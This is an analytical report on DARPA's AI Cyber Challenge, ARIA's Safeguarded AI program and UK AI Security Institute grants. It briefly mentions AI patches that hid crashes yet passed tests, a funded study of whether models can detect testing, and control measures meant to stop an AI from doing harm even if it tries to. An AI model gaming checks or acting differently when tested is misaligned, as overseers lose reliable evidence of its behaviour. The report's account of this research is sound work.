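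These rules affected who won money. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, but a bug in its software blocked most of its patches and it came sixth. Trail of Bits, a security company in New York, ranked fifth at finding flaws but second overall. Theori, a team of US and South Korean researchers, had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty. It lost 16.3 points to the penalty and came third, which paid $1.5 million less than second.

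In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, program manager Andrew Carney said the competition emphasized patching because many efforts to automate discovery already existed, but there was a gap in producing patches. DARPA may therefore value discovery more than the points suggest, and may have awarded extra points for patching because it expected others to neglect it.

### The prize money

DARPA's prizes add up as follows. The last two columns come from Zhang and colleagues and cover only the scored round of the final.

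| Team | Small-business award | Semifinal | Final | Total prizes | Final score | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | – | $2m | $4m | $6m | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $1m | $2m | $3m | $6m | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | – | $2m | $1.5m | $3.5m | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | – | $2m | – | $2m | 153.7 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 135.9 | $57,800 |
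| 42-b3yond-6ug | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | $1m | $2m | – | $3m | 9.6 | $7,800 |
| Zellic, VERSATIL and PANACEA | $3m | – | – | $3m | – | – |
| Total | $7m | $14m | $8.5m | $29.5m | | $355,500 |

The prizes add up to $29.5 million, which matches the total on DARPA's *AIxCC* program page. All of it counts as awards because DARPA had named a recipient for every prize by August 2025. The finalists had to release their systems as open source to collect their prizes, and all seven had done so by September.

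DARPA awarded more than 70% of the money before the final. Trail of Bits won as much in total as Team Atlanta despite scoring little more than half as many points, and Lacrosse won $3 million although its system barely scored. Prize totals are therefore a poor guide to which systems worked, but they show that DARPA was willing to support seven different attempts for a year before it knew which would succeed. In December 2023, it added $4 million so that seven teams rather than five could reach the final.

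In March 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that ARPA-H was committing an additional $20 million to reward top performers and help bring the technology into health care. DARPA's stated prize total was $29.5 million both before and after this announcement. ARPA-H's money may have replaced some of DARPA's or gone to work outside the prizes, so adding the $20 million to the prize total could count some of it twice.

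After the final, the two agencies committed another $1.4 million to put the systems to use. DARPA's director said teams would earn the money in $10,000 steps, up to $200,000 per team, as they introduced their tools into critical software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, payment depends on measurable adoption by important infrastructure organizations. The prizes for building and testing the systems totaled 21 times the $1.4 million for adoption, although part of ARPA-H's $20 million may also have supported adoption.

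Companies' donations to the challenge are separate from public spending. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $1.05 million in all, after smaller donations for the semifinal. CyberScoop lists Microsoft as a fourth $350,000 donor, but DARPA describes Microsoft's contribution separately, as cloud credits for the semifinal and expert advice.

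According to DARPA, each finalist received $150,000 in donated model credits, while Zhang and colleagues report a budget of $50,000 per team, plus $85,000 for cloud computing. The donated credits also covered system development, so the $50,000 is probably the limit for the scored round.

### What the systems found

In the final, the systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to produce a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal.

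DARPA has published two sets of percentages for these results. At the award ceremony, it said the systems had found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). It later found that there had been only 63 planted flaws, which raised the percentages to 86% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, after leaving out five challenges that earned no points because they lacked a fuzzing harness, the small program that passes test inputs to the software. The seven flaws dropped from the total may have been in those challenges.

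The corrected announcement also says, incorrectly, that teams patched 68% of the flaws "identified". They patched 43 of the 54 planted flaws that the systems found, or 80%. The 68% figure is the share of all 63 planted flaws.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18, six in C code and 12 in Java. The systems produced 11 patches for them, all in Java. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the competition database, count 25 unplanted flaws in ten projects, with 12 patched. DARPA published its figures before disclosure to maintainers was complete, which may explain the difference.

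The systems did about equally well on planted flaws in C and Java, but that result may not hold for real flaws, given the lack of patches for real flaws in C. Most of the real Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are stack overflows or out-of-memory errors, which can crash a service but are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker take control of a computer.

### The cost of $152 per task

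DARPA says the systems cost about $152 per competition task. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney's slides from the ceremony, gives this figure as the cost of each successful proof, patch, SARIF assessment or bundle. The slides put total spending on computing and models at $359,000, slightly more than the sum of the team costs above. Language models accounted for $82,000 of that total.

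At $152 per success, $359,000 corresponds to about 2,360 successes. However, teams' points for proofs, patches and SARIF assessments, together with the 91 correct bundles that Zhang and colleagues report, correspond to only 400 to 700 scoring submissions. The rest must be successes that earned no points. These were most likely repeated proofs of the same flaw, since the rules did not penalize them and Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 for one flaw before it crashed. If only scoring submissions are counted, each cost roughly $500 to $900.

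DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is loose because a bounty normally pays for one flaw that the company did not already know about, whereas a contest success could be a correct yes-or-no verdict on a warning. The spending also covers only cloud and model bills, not two years of engineers' work or any time that maintainers would spend reviewing the results.

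A fairer figure is the cost per distinct flaw repaired. The systems patched 43 planted flaws and, by DARPA's count, 11 real ones, at about $6,600 per flaw. That estimate is too high for normal use because seven systems searched the same code and often repaired the same flaw, but it still leaves out all labor costs.

The cost per point also varied between teams. Trail of Bits (2025) advertised its own cost as $181 per point. Team Atlanta, which scored highest, spent $263 per point, while Theori spent $151.

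### What decided the result

Reliability mattered more than clever methods. The organizers released challenges in seven phases, and Team Atlanta's system kept scoring throughout. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third phase, and Theori's after the fourth. Other teams lost points because large programs filled their disks, or because a project's build process differed from the one their software was designed to handle.

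To test how much skill the challenges required, Zhang and colleagues tried basic tools on the same 63 flaws. A standard fuzzer found 34 of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 when the researchers gave it the proofs, and a simple security agent patched 31. The model costs for both agents came to about $340. These were laboratory conditions, and no tool had to both find a flaw and repair it. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that a system that reliably applied these basic methods would have finished in the top three.

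Language models did make a difference. The contest systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzer missed, including 14 in Java. Triggering many of them required an input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF, which random changes rarely produce. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was checking a recent change, which strongly suggested where to look.

Producing correct patches is the biggest unsolved problem. Among patches that had passed every automated test, human reviewers rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code and 26 of 57 from the simpler agent. Some patches hid the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop after a fixed number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that made it endless. Other patches broke parts of the program that the tests did not cover.

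The contest systems mostly did better, but they also produced wrong patches that passed the automated checks. The contest scored patches with automated tests, so some of the 43 planted flaws that DARPA counts as patched may not have been fixed correctly. The Great Refactor has much the same problem with its translations.

All the systems failed on some of the same flaws. Two flaws in curl, a tool for transferring data, required encryption or similar calculations that the models kept getting wrong. For seven Java flaws, neither the contest systems nor the laboratory tools produced a valid patch. Four of these were infinite loops, which leave little information about where the mistake is.

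### From the contest to everyday use

A maintainer can download any of the seven systems for free, but running one is harder. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists built them for large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge. A volunteer may have one computer and no budget. The maintainer also needs access to language models and a way to fit the system into the project's process for reporting and fixing bugs. In the contest, the organizers also supplied the fuzzing harnesses.

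Some of the systems' builders have tried to remove these obstacles. Trail of Bits released a version of its system, Buttercup, that runs on a laptop. Researchers at Georgia Tech, where much of Team Atlanta is based, started OSS-CRS, a project to make the systems easier for open-source developers to use. These efforts are useful, but they don't guarantee that maintainers will use the tools. The $1.4 million fund offers a rough measure of adoption, since full payment would require 140 separate steps toward it.

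The 2025 finalists relied mainly on models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were more than a year old by late 2026. Newer models should be better at understanding code and writing patches, and may make some of the finalists' elaborate designs unnecessary. Claude Code had already shown how much a general agent could do with an older model. But a better model will not by itself prevent full disks or broken builds, which badly hurt several teams' results.

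The contest's challenges could be used to test how much newer models have improved. The test would have to account for models trained on the published flaws and patches. The organizers avoided this problem in 2025 by planting mostly new flaws.

DARPA announced a two-year contest and completed it, so the end of the prizes does not indicate that the agency lost interest in cyber defense. DARPA usually aims to prove that something is possible and then pass it on. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for information technology, said the agency had taken "that technical miracle off the table".

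### TRACTOR and AI Forge

DARPA also funds the approach that The Great Refactor proposes. Intel built its translation tool for DARPA's TRACTOR research program, short for Translating All C to Rust. The contest's organizers planted 40 flaws in C code, the great majority of them memory errors, which such translation targets. They planted the other 23 in Java, where translating C would not have helped. DARPA's support for both approaches suggests that it sees patching as necessary even if translation succeeds.

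AI Forge is a different kind of work. DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced this research program in June 2026, in collaboration with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* page says it will support research on understanding how AI systems work, controlling them, and making them withstand attacks. This makes it AI safety research, although its purpose is national security.

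DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the program by saying that many AI problems that matter for national security get too little attention because they have no immediate commercial use. NSF's involvement shows that it supports security-related AI research through a program other than X-Labs, which had no security topic among its first five.

DARPA (2026) began AI Forge by giving universities three weeks in June to describe their capabilities and research interests. Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a commercial listing of grants, shows a later call for university-led teams with a deadline of August 24, 2026, and amounts of $750,000 to $3 million. The listing advises applicants to check these figures against the official notice. If the amounts are the limits for each award, a typical university team could receive about as much as a semifinalist in the AI Cyber Challenge. But the range does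 not show the program's total spending, so it isn't yet enough to compare DARPA's priorities for cyber defense and AI safety.

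## ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British research funder created by Parliament and sponsored by the government's science and technology department. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program has run since mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. The program began as AI safety research, which ARIA planned to test on problems such as running power grids and designing clinical trials. In 2026 ARIA made cybersecurity the main application instead. It wants teams to prove that whole classes of flaws are absent, whereas DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge rewarded systems for finding and patching flaws.

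### The original design

In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's founding thesis, David Dalrymple called the approach "constructing safety by design". The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as AI designed to identify and reduce the safety risks of other AI agents.

For a power grid, the process would go roughly as follows. Engineers, with help from AI, write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the grid behaves and how uncertain that behavior is. They also write a specification of acceptable outcomes, which might, for example, allow the AI to raise the risk of a blackout by only a tiny amount compared with doing nothing. An AI then proposes a way to control the grid and provides a certificate, which is evidence that the proposal meets the specification in the model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and operators use only proposals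 that pass.

Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. For example, one of the program's research teams studies certificates called supermartingales. A supermartingale is a function V that gives each state of the system a non-negative number, which is at least 1 in every dangerous state. If the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than its current value from every safe state, then the chance of ever reaching danger from a starting state s is at most V(s). A grid that starts at V = 0.001 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance. An AI may need a huge search to find V, but the checker only has to confirm the inequalities.

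The guarantee holds only for the model. If the engineers leave a type of storm out of the model, the proof does not cover it. ARIA therefore also wants monitors that compare the real system with the model while the system runs.

### The parts and their budgets

ARIA originally divided the program into tools, machine learning and applications. The table shows how much ARIA planned to spend on each call, where it stated an amount.

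| Part | Purpose | Planned | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and certificates | £3.5m | Funded 22 projects |
| Infrastructure and interaction | Software to store and check proofs, and interfaces for people to review them | £14.2m | Funded |
| Social and legal questions | Who sets acceptable risks, and how to govern the technology | – | Funded six teams |
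| Machine learning | AI that could do the gatekeeper's work | £18m | Canceled the main phase |
| Physical applications | Uses in energy, medicine, telecoms and similar fields | – | Funded nine teams, dropped the second phase |
| Cybersecurity (added 2026) | Software with proven security properties | £20m | Funded eight projects |

ARIA (2024) announced a first call worth £3.5 million. If ARIA awarded all of it, the 22 theory projects on its *Safeguarded AI* list of funded teams received an average of about £160,000 each. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a government-backed listing, reports £14.2 million for infrastructure and interaction, with three to six teams expected and a decision after 12 months on whether each should continue. The program's social and legal work comes closest to coordination tools, because ARIA wanted methods for groups to deliberate and bargain over acceptable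 risks.

ARIA planned to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single nonprofit with strong governance and security. In a first phase, it offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

A notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, listed energy, infectious disease, climate and weather, aircraft and spaceflight, and robots as candidate physical applications. Nine teams had funding by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains.

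ARIA later moved the £18 million to tools. That brings the tools and cybersecurity calls to £55.7 million, leaving only £3.3 million for the six social and legal teams, the nine application teams and the first phase of machine learning. But these sums are commitments, and some calls may have cost less than planned, or the total may have grown.

### Why ARIA changed course

Proposals for the main machine learning phase were due on October 1, 2025, but ARIA had stopped the selection by late November. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five leading AI models had exceeded his expectations. He expected that many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon anyway, and thought he would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive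 agreed.

The cancellation is a clear case of a funder leaving a field because others were about to do the work. Dalrymple still wanted AI that could write proofs, but he no longer thought ARIA's £18 million would make it arrive much sooner. ARIA put the money into tools for such AI to use, which shows that it was still interested in AI for proofs.

ARIA dropped the second phase of physical applications for a different reason. The gatekeeper was supposed to show that companies could offer powerful AI more safely than through a general-purpose chat service. That would do little good if anyone could get an equally powerful model without a gatekeeper. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote a revised thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded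 AI*. It adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She therefore shifted the aim to making society more resilient.

Secure software also helps against attackers who use an unrestricted AI, while a gatekeeper can only restrain an AI that passes through it. ARIA let the existing application teams finish their projects and considered extensions for a few. It also continues to support AI safety research elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists it among the backers of the Alignment Project, a British grant scheme.

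### The case for proof

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call document, begins with how quickly AI now finds flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and a later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Defenders can use the same models to find and patch flaws first. Ammann supports that work, but argues in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that it cannot end the contest with attackers. Better models help both sides find flaws about equally, but defenders also have to install each patch on machines that may be old or have to keep running. Each patch fixes only one flaw. A proof that a program never does anything outside its specification would leave attackers no flaws to find within the limits of that specification.

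The best evidence that formal verification works is HACMS, a DARPA program led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. The obstacle has been the labor required. Proving the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or some 340 lines per person per year.

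ARIA expects AI to cut this cost. It cites a test with 12,504 specifications, in which general-purpose models produced code with a proof that it met the specification for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A small checker can verify each proof, so nobody has to trust the model. But the test supplied the specifications, and Ammann acknowledges that writing the right one for a real system remains hard. AI may therefore remove most of the labor of proof, but there is still a risk of proving that code meets the wrong specification.

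ARIA limits its argument to what it calls "pure cyber", meaning attacks that make code behave in ways its designers did not intend. This excludes phishing, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would prevent less than half of the damage.

ARIA values a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more worldwide. It starts from an estimate of £5 trillion in losses in 2020 and notes that the earlier trend would imply £10 trillion by 2025. It then takes 30–40% of the lower figure, which gives £1.5–2 trillion. The arithmetic is cautious, but the losses are very uncertain, and achieving the benefit would require changing most of the world's important software. ARIA's valuation is therefore an argument for the field as a whole and does not estimate what £20 million could achieve.

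### What teams must deliver

The call has two tracks. ARIA planned to fund three to six Blue Teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each to build and prove software, and one independent Red Team at £2–3 million to attack it.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building a component and proving that it meets its specification. The Red Team then attacks it for one week, and the Blue Team spends the last week studying the results and agreeing on a new target with ARIA. The Red Team can watch the work throughout. The program includes a Red Team because software can be insecure even when its proof is valid, for example if the specification omits a form of attack or the hardware does not behave as assumed.

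One of ARIA's six example targets is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to computers remotely. The attacker can send the server any bytes. The team must prove that the server either handles them as the SSH standard requires or rejects them, that no input can corrupt its memory, and that nobody gets a session without valid authentication. The proof assumes that the encryption routines and the operating system are correct.

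Of the six examples, three protect ordinary network connections, two restrain AI systems, and one is a program that checks proofs. One of the AI examples would force every output of a model through a series of checks before it could affect anything outside. This is a modest version of the gatekeeper. The proof would show that no output can skip the checks, but not that the checks make good decisions.

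Teams must deliver software that is ready for real use and publish its specifications and proofs. They keep ownership of the software, but if they take no steps to commercialize or deploy it within a year of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the code.

ARIA expects each Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend an average of up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. A team that starts at the beginning has time for about seven cycles, so its computing could cost £1.4 million, or 40–56% of its award. The Great Refactor budgets about 5% for AI, so ARIA is betting much more heavily that machines can do the checking.

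Reviewers judge Blue Team proposals on six criteria:

- The target must matter, in that proving it correct would remove whole classes of attack at an important point.
- The proposal must define the target, the threat and the remaining assumptions precisely.
- AI must make possible work that people could not manage alone.
- The team must deal with legal and ethical risks and be honest about what its proofs cover.
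- The team must have the skill and motivation to keep choosing ambitious targets.
- The project must benefit the UK, which usually means spending more than half the money there.

ARIA gives its criteria no numerical weights and makes its final choice by considering the portfolio as a whole. Even someone who read the reviewers' opinions of the weakest winning proposal would therefore learn little about how good a proposal had to be to win.

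### The awards

ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call had allowed for at most seven teams, including the Red Team. At the advertised rates, eight projects would cost roughly £20–28 million, so ARIA has probably awarded about as much as it first promised, or more.

The call also remains open to new Blue Teams. Innovate UK Business Connect lists a second cut-off on October 31, 2026, with the same £2.5–3.5 million per team. ARIA says on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page that it expects to support only a small number of projects this way and may make no awards in some rounds. Neither that page nor the main program page gives the number of applicants, but ARIA exceeded its planned number of teams, so it evidently found enough proposals it liked.

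### A higher priority or a convenient test?

ARIA may have turned to cybersecurity because it came to see cyber defense as more important. It may also have wanted an easy place to test its tools, since programmers can specify software far more exactly than engineers can model a power grid.

The timing favors the first explanation. Software was just as easy to specify in 2024, when ARIA was considering grids, epidemics and aircraft. Ammann writes that ARIA had to widen the scope of applications to admit projects purely about cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped its planned call for physical applications to make the change, and said the need in cybersecurity was the most acute and time-sensitive. Funding records rarely show such a direct choice between two fields. The demands on teams also support the first explanation, because ARIA rejects projects that would stop at a prototype or produce only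 tools, while a test of the tools would need only a convincing demonstration.

But better AI also made software a more convenient test than it had been in 2024, because models had learned to write proofs about code. When Dalrymple explained in 2025 why he favored software such as a formally verified firewall, he mentioned protecting power and water systems from hackers. But when asked why such applications were the most useful, he cited the faster feedback in information technology and the need for tools that help people oversee research done by AI.

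The call's limits are the best evidence for the second explanation. ARIA will not fund a team that proposes to patch flaws quickly without proofs, however many attacks that might stop. The call also excludes phishing and supplier attacks, which belong to what ARIA estimates is the larger part of the damage. A funder that started from the problem of cyberattacks would probably have allowed other methods. ARIA has also assigned at least £35.7 million to general tools, well above the £20 million it first offered for cybersecurity. Ammann calls cybersecurity the "initial focus" and hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

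The two explanations fit different decisions. ARIA committed itself to mathematical proof in 2024 and has kept to it through every change since. The growing danger from AI-assisted hackers then seems to have led it to apply proof to cybersecurity first. The awards are therefore good evidence that ARIA ranks cyber defense above other uses of proof, such as managing power grids, but weak evidence that it ranks cyber defense above screening DNA orders or improving public debate, where exact specifications are much harder to write. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. If ARIA holds one and chooses energy or transport while cyberattacks are still getting worse, cybersecurity will look more like a place to test the method than a lasting priority.

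## The UK AI Security Institute's grant schemes

The AI Security Institute tests powerful AI models for the British government and studies how to reduce the risks they pose. It is part of the same department that sponsors ARIA. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The institute has run three grant schemes since 2024. It published the number of applications for two of them, so outsiders can calculate their success rates, which they can't do for ARIA's cybersecurity call.

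| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Subject | Risks from the use of AI across society | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience | Keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intent |
| Who could lead a project | UK organizations | Universities and nonprofits in any country | Organizations in any country, including companies |
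| Size of grant | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–200,000 | £50,000–1 million |
| Money promised | £8.5m, including £4m for the first phase | £5m | Over £15m, later over £27m |
| Applications | Over 300 | Not published | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not published | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Not published | 60 |
| Success rate | Under 6.7% | – | Under 7.5% |
| Money awarded | Up to £4m | Not published | Over £27m |
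| Average award | Up to £200,000 | – | About £450,000 |

### The Systemic Safety Grants

The institute uses "systemic AI safety" to mean the study of harm that comes from how society uses AI, rather than from what a single model can do. In May 2024 ministers offered up to £8.5 million for this research. They wanted to protect society from risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*.

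The call, which opened that October, covered defensive uses of AI. *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the AI Security Institute's post opening the call, says systemic safety includes ways to make critical infrastructure less vulnerable to cyberattacks, "including by leveraging frontier AI defensively".

More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel then judged their merit and likely impact, and the institute chose the final 20. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) shows that the government had expected since May to make about 20 grants, so the low success rate mainly reflects how many people applied. The other 62 shortlisted proposals suggest that the field had more respectable applicants than the scheme could fund.

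The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the winning projects' titles, leaders and organizations, but not their abstracts or individual grant amounts. The classification below therefore relies on the titles and, where a title is unclear, on the institute's brief description of the portfolio. A project counts as a defensive tool only if it would build AI that protects people or systems. The second category covers projects on the behavior, design or security of AI systems, with those on agents (AI systems that act on their own) counted separately. The remaining projects study a risk from using AI or help people manage one.

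| What the project does | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a defensive AI tool | 1 | Agents that help people judge whether information is reliable |
| Studies or improves AI agents | 4 | Safety of agents that operate computers; cooperation among agents in telecoms |
| Studies or secures other AI systems | 2 | Keeping data confidential while a model processes it; how AI should make hard choices |
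| Studies a risk from using AI, or helps people manage it | 13 | Disinformation during security incidents; AI in courts; training for workers |

The one defensive tool is epistemic and comes from researchers at Oxford, McGill University and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. The agents mentioned in its title check information and are not the subject of the research.

A more generous count would reach three. One doubtful project is AEGIS, an AI guide for investment strategies whose acronym suggests protection. The institute's description mentions finance only as a field where projects map and reduce risks, so AEGIS is in the last row. The other is about AI that can work out where somebody took a photograph. The researchers plan to reduce that threat to privacy and might build a tool to do it.

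In most of the 13 projects in the last row, AI is the hazard, and the protection comes from training, regulation or better procedures. For example, one team is working out how to investigate AI accidents and learn from them, while another is preparing union members for AI at work. None of the 13 is a defensive use of AI or safety research on AI in the strict sense.

The awards only partly match the government's stated priorities. Two of the 20 titles concern misinformation, which is close to the promised work on deepfakes. None is about defending infrastructure against hackers, although ministers had named cyberattacks as a main concern. Without the other 62 shortlisted titles, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute turned such projects down or never received good ones.

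The first phase was also meant to be exploratory. The institute aimed to understand the risks, build a research community, and identify promising remedies to promote in later phases. Defensive tools would most likely have received money in those phases, so it matters what happened to the rest of the £8.5 million.

### The missing £4.5 million

The twenty grants were worth at most £200,000 each, so they used no more than £4 million of the £8.5 million total, leaving at least £4.5 million. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* promised the remaining money "as further phases are launched". The institute had also said it would invite larger proposals after the exploratory ones, and the government had suggested that the best projects could receive longer-term funding.

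No second phase appears to have followed. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, reports in *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* that the department confirmed a second phase of £4–4.5 million in July 2025 and planned to call for proposals that October. No official announcement seems to support this. In August 2025 the institute was encouraging rejected first-phase applicants to try the Alignment Project, which would have been odd advice if a more suitable call were two months away.

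Some of the money may have gone to the Challenge Fund, which was about the right size and included societal resilience. But the government did not present the fund as a continuation when launching it, and may not have spent the £4.5 million at all. Either way, there is no known award from that commitment. The lack of a successor to the first phase is fairly good evidence that systemic safety became a lower priority than ministers had suggested in 2024.

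### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* says the institute would favor innovations that nobody would pursue without its support. This criterion is close to the "but for" reasoning of charitable funders.

Research Connect's listing *AISI Challenge Fund* gives four priority areas: alignment, safeguards (protections that stop people from misusing a model), control (preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to) and societal resilience (preparing institutions and infrastructure for AI's effects).

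Three of the four concern AI systems themselves. Defensive uses fit most obviously under societal resilience, although the AI Security Institute also invited work in "fields such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse" on its *Grants* page.

The institute does not appear to have published a list of recipients. The government had promised to announce the winners within 12 weeks, but the call stayed open until August 1, 2025. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), a government procurement site, was last edited on October 27, 2025, and shows the call as closed but lists no winner. Under the site's standard wording, "closed" may mean that the department is still considering applicants or that it found none suitable.

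By August 2025 the institute was directing unsuccessful applicants to the Alignment Project, so it had reviewed at least some applications by then. If it awarded the full £5 million, it made between 25 and 100 grants. It may have awarded far less, so the £5 million can be treated only as a commitment.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger and has the narrowest scope of the three. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks applicants to address either control or alignment. An AI tool that patches hospital software would do neither. The institute accepted work on the security of AI software and hardware, and welcomed non-technical research, as long as it was linked to AI safety.

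Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the scheme with the spending of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder in the field. Open Philanthropy had supported about $12 million of technical work on alignment and oversight the year before, less than the British scheme began with for a single round.

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. A proposal had to meet all five, and requesting more money did not count against it. Each shortlisted team then had about three weeks to improve its plan with help from a researcher at the institute, who took no part in the final decision.

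The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those (59%), spread over eight countries. In its earlier Systemic Safety Grants, more than a quarter of applicants reached the shortlist, and a quarter of those won grants. The overall success rates are almost the same, but if the institute counted only full proposals, as NSF does, the Alignment Project's rate would be more than twice the earlier scheme's.

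Descriptions of four awards show how varied the research is:

- **AI design.** LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- **Economics.** Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI under control. They are also studying what designers should let an AI system remember or make it forget.
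- **Training methods.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a way of training models whose results follow a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict and steer what a model becomes.
- **Testing.** Researchers in Germany are studying whether models can tell when somebody is testing them. The two-year grant pays for five full-time researchers, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety*.

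All four are safety research on AI. LawZero comes closest to a defensive use because its system would also track where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, but this is meant to help the model separate fact from opinion and avoid picking up bad behavior from people. The institute chose the first three examples to show the range of the portfolio, so they are not a random sample. The scope of the call is better evidence about the other 56 projects, and it leaves little room for defensive uses.

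### Available or awarded?

In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said that the Alignment Project's funding of over £27 million was "now available" and was backing some 60 projects. By August, the AI Security Institute's project website, *The Alignment Project*, stated that the first round had awarded the money to more than 60 projects.

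If the February wording meant that some of the £27 million was left for a second round, the first 60 projects could have received much less than the full amount. If they had shared only the original £15 million, the average award would have been £250,000.

OpenAI's account of its contribution supports the August statement. The company gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million) when the institute announced the winners. In Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said the money would increase the number of vetted projects the scheme could support, not create a new program or selection process. Because the institute had already assessed those proposals, at least this part of the new money was for the first round. The August statement is also more recent and more specific than the other, so £27 million is best treated as the amount awarded, an average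 of about £450,000 per grant.

That average is somewhat uncertain. Companies could receive investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant, and recipients could also get computing credits, but the institute does not say whether the £27 million includes either. A few projects could also have received far more than the rest, since the £1 million limit was flexible.

The new money probably raised the success rate too. At £450,000 per project, the original £15 million would have funded about 33 projects, or about 4% of applications. The institute funded 60, and there is no sign that it changed its standard.

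Much of the £27 million has probably not reached the researchers yet. The institute normally pays each month for work already done, once the team has reported on its milestones. It recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and a two-year project that started in early 2026 will receive its last payment in 2028.

### Why the Alignment Project is larger

The Alignment Project awarded almost seven times as much money as the Systemic Safety Grants. It had about 2.7 times as many applications, a success rate about 1.1 times as high, and an average award 2.25 times as large. The difference therefore comes almost entirely from the number of applications and the size of the awards.

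The difference in applications is weak evidence of the institute's priorities, because the earlier scheme, on systemic risks, required a lead organization in the UK, while the Alignment Project was open to the world. The limits on award size are better evidence, because the institute set them before it saw any proposals. The normal limit was £1 million for the Alignment Project and £200,000 for the earlier scheme. Some of this gap could reflect cost, since experiments on large models need expensive computing, while a study of AI in courts may need little more than salaries. But the institute also started the Alignment Project with almost four times the £4 million it had set aside for the first phase of the earlier scheme.

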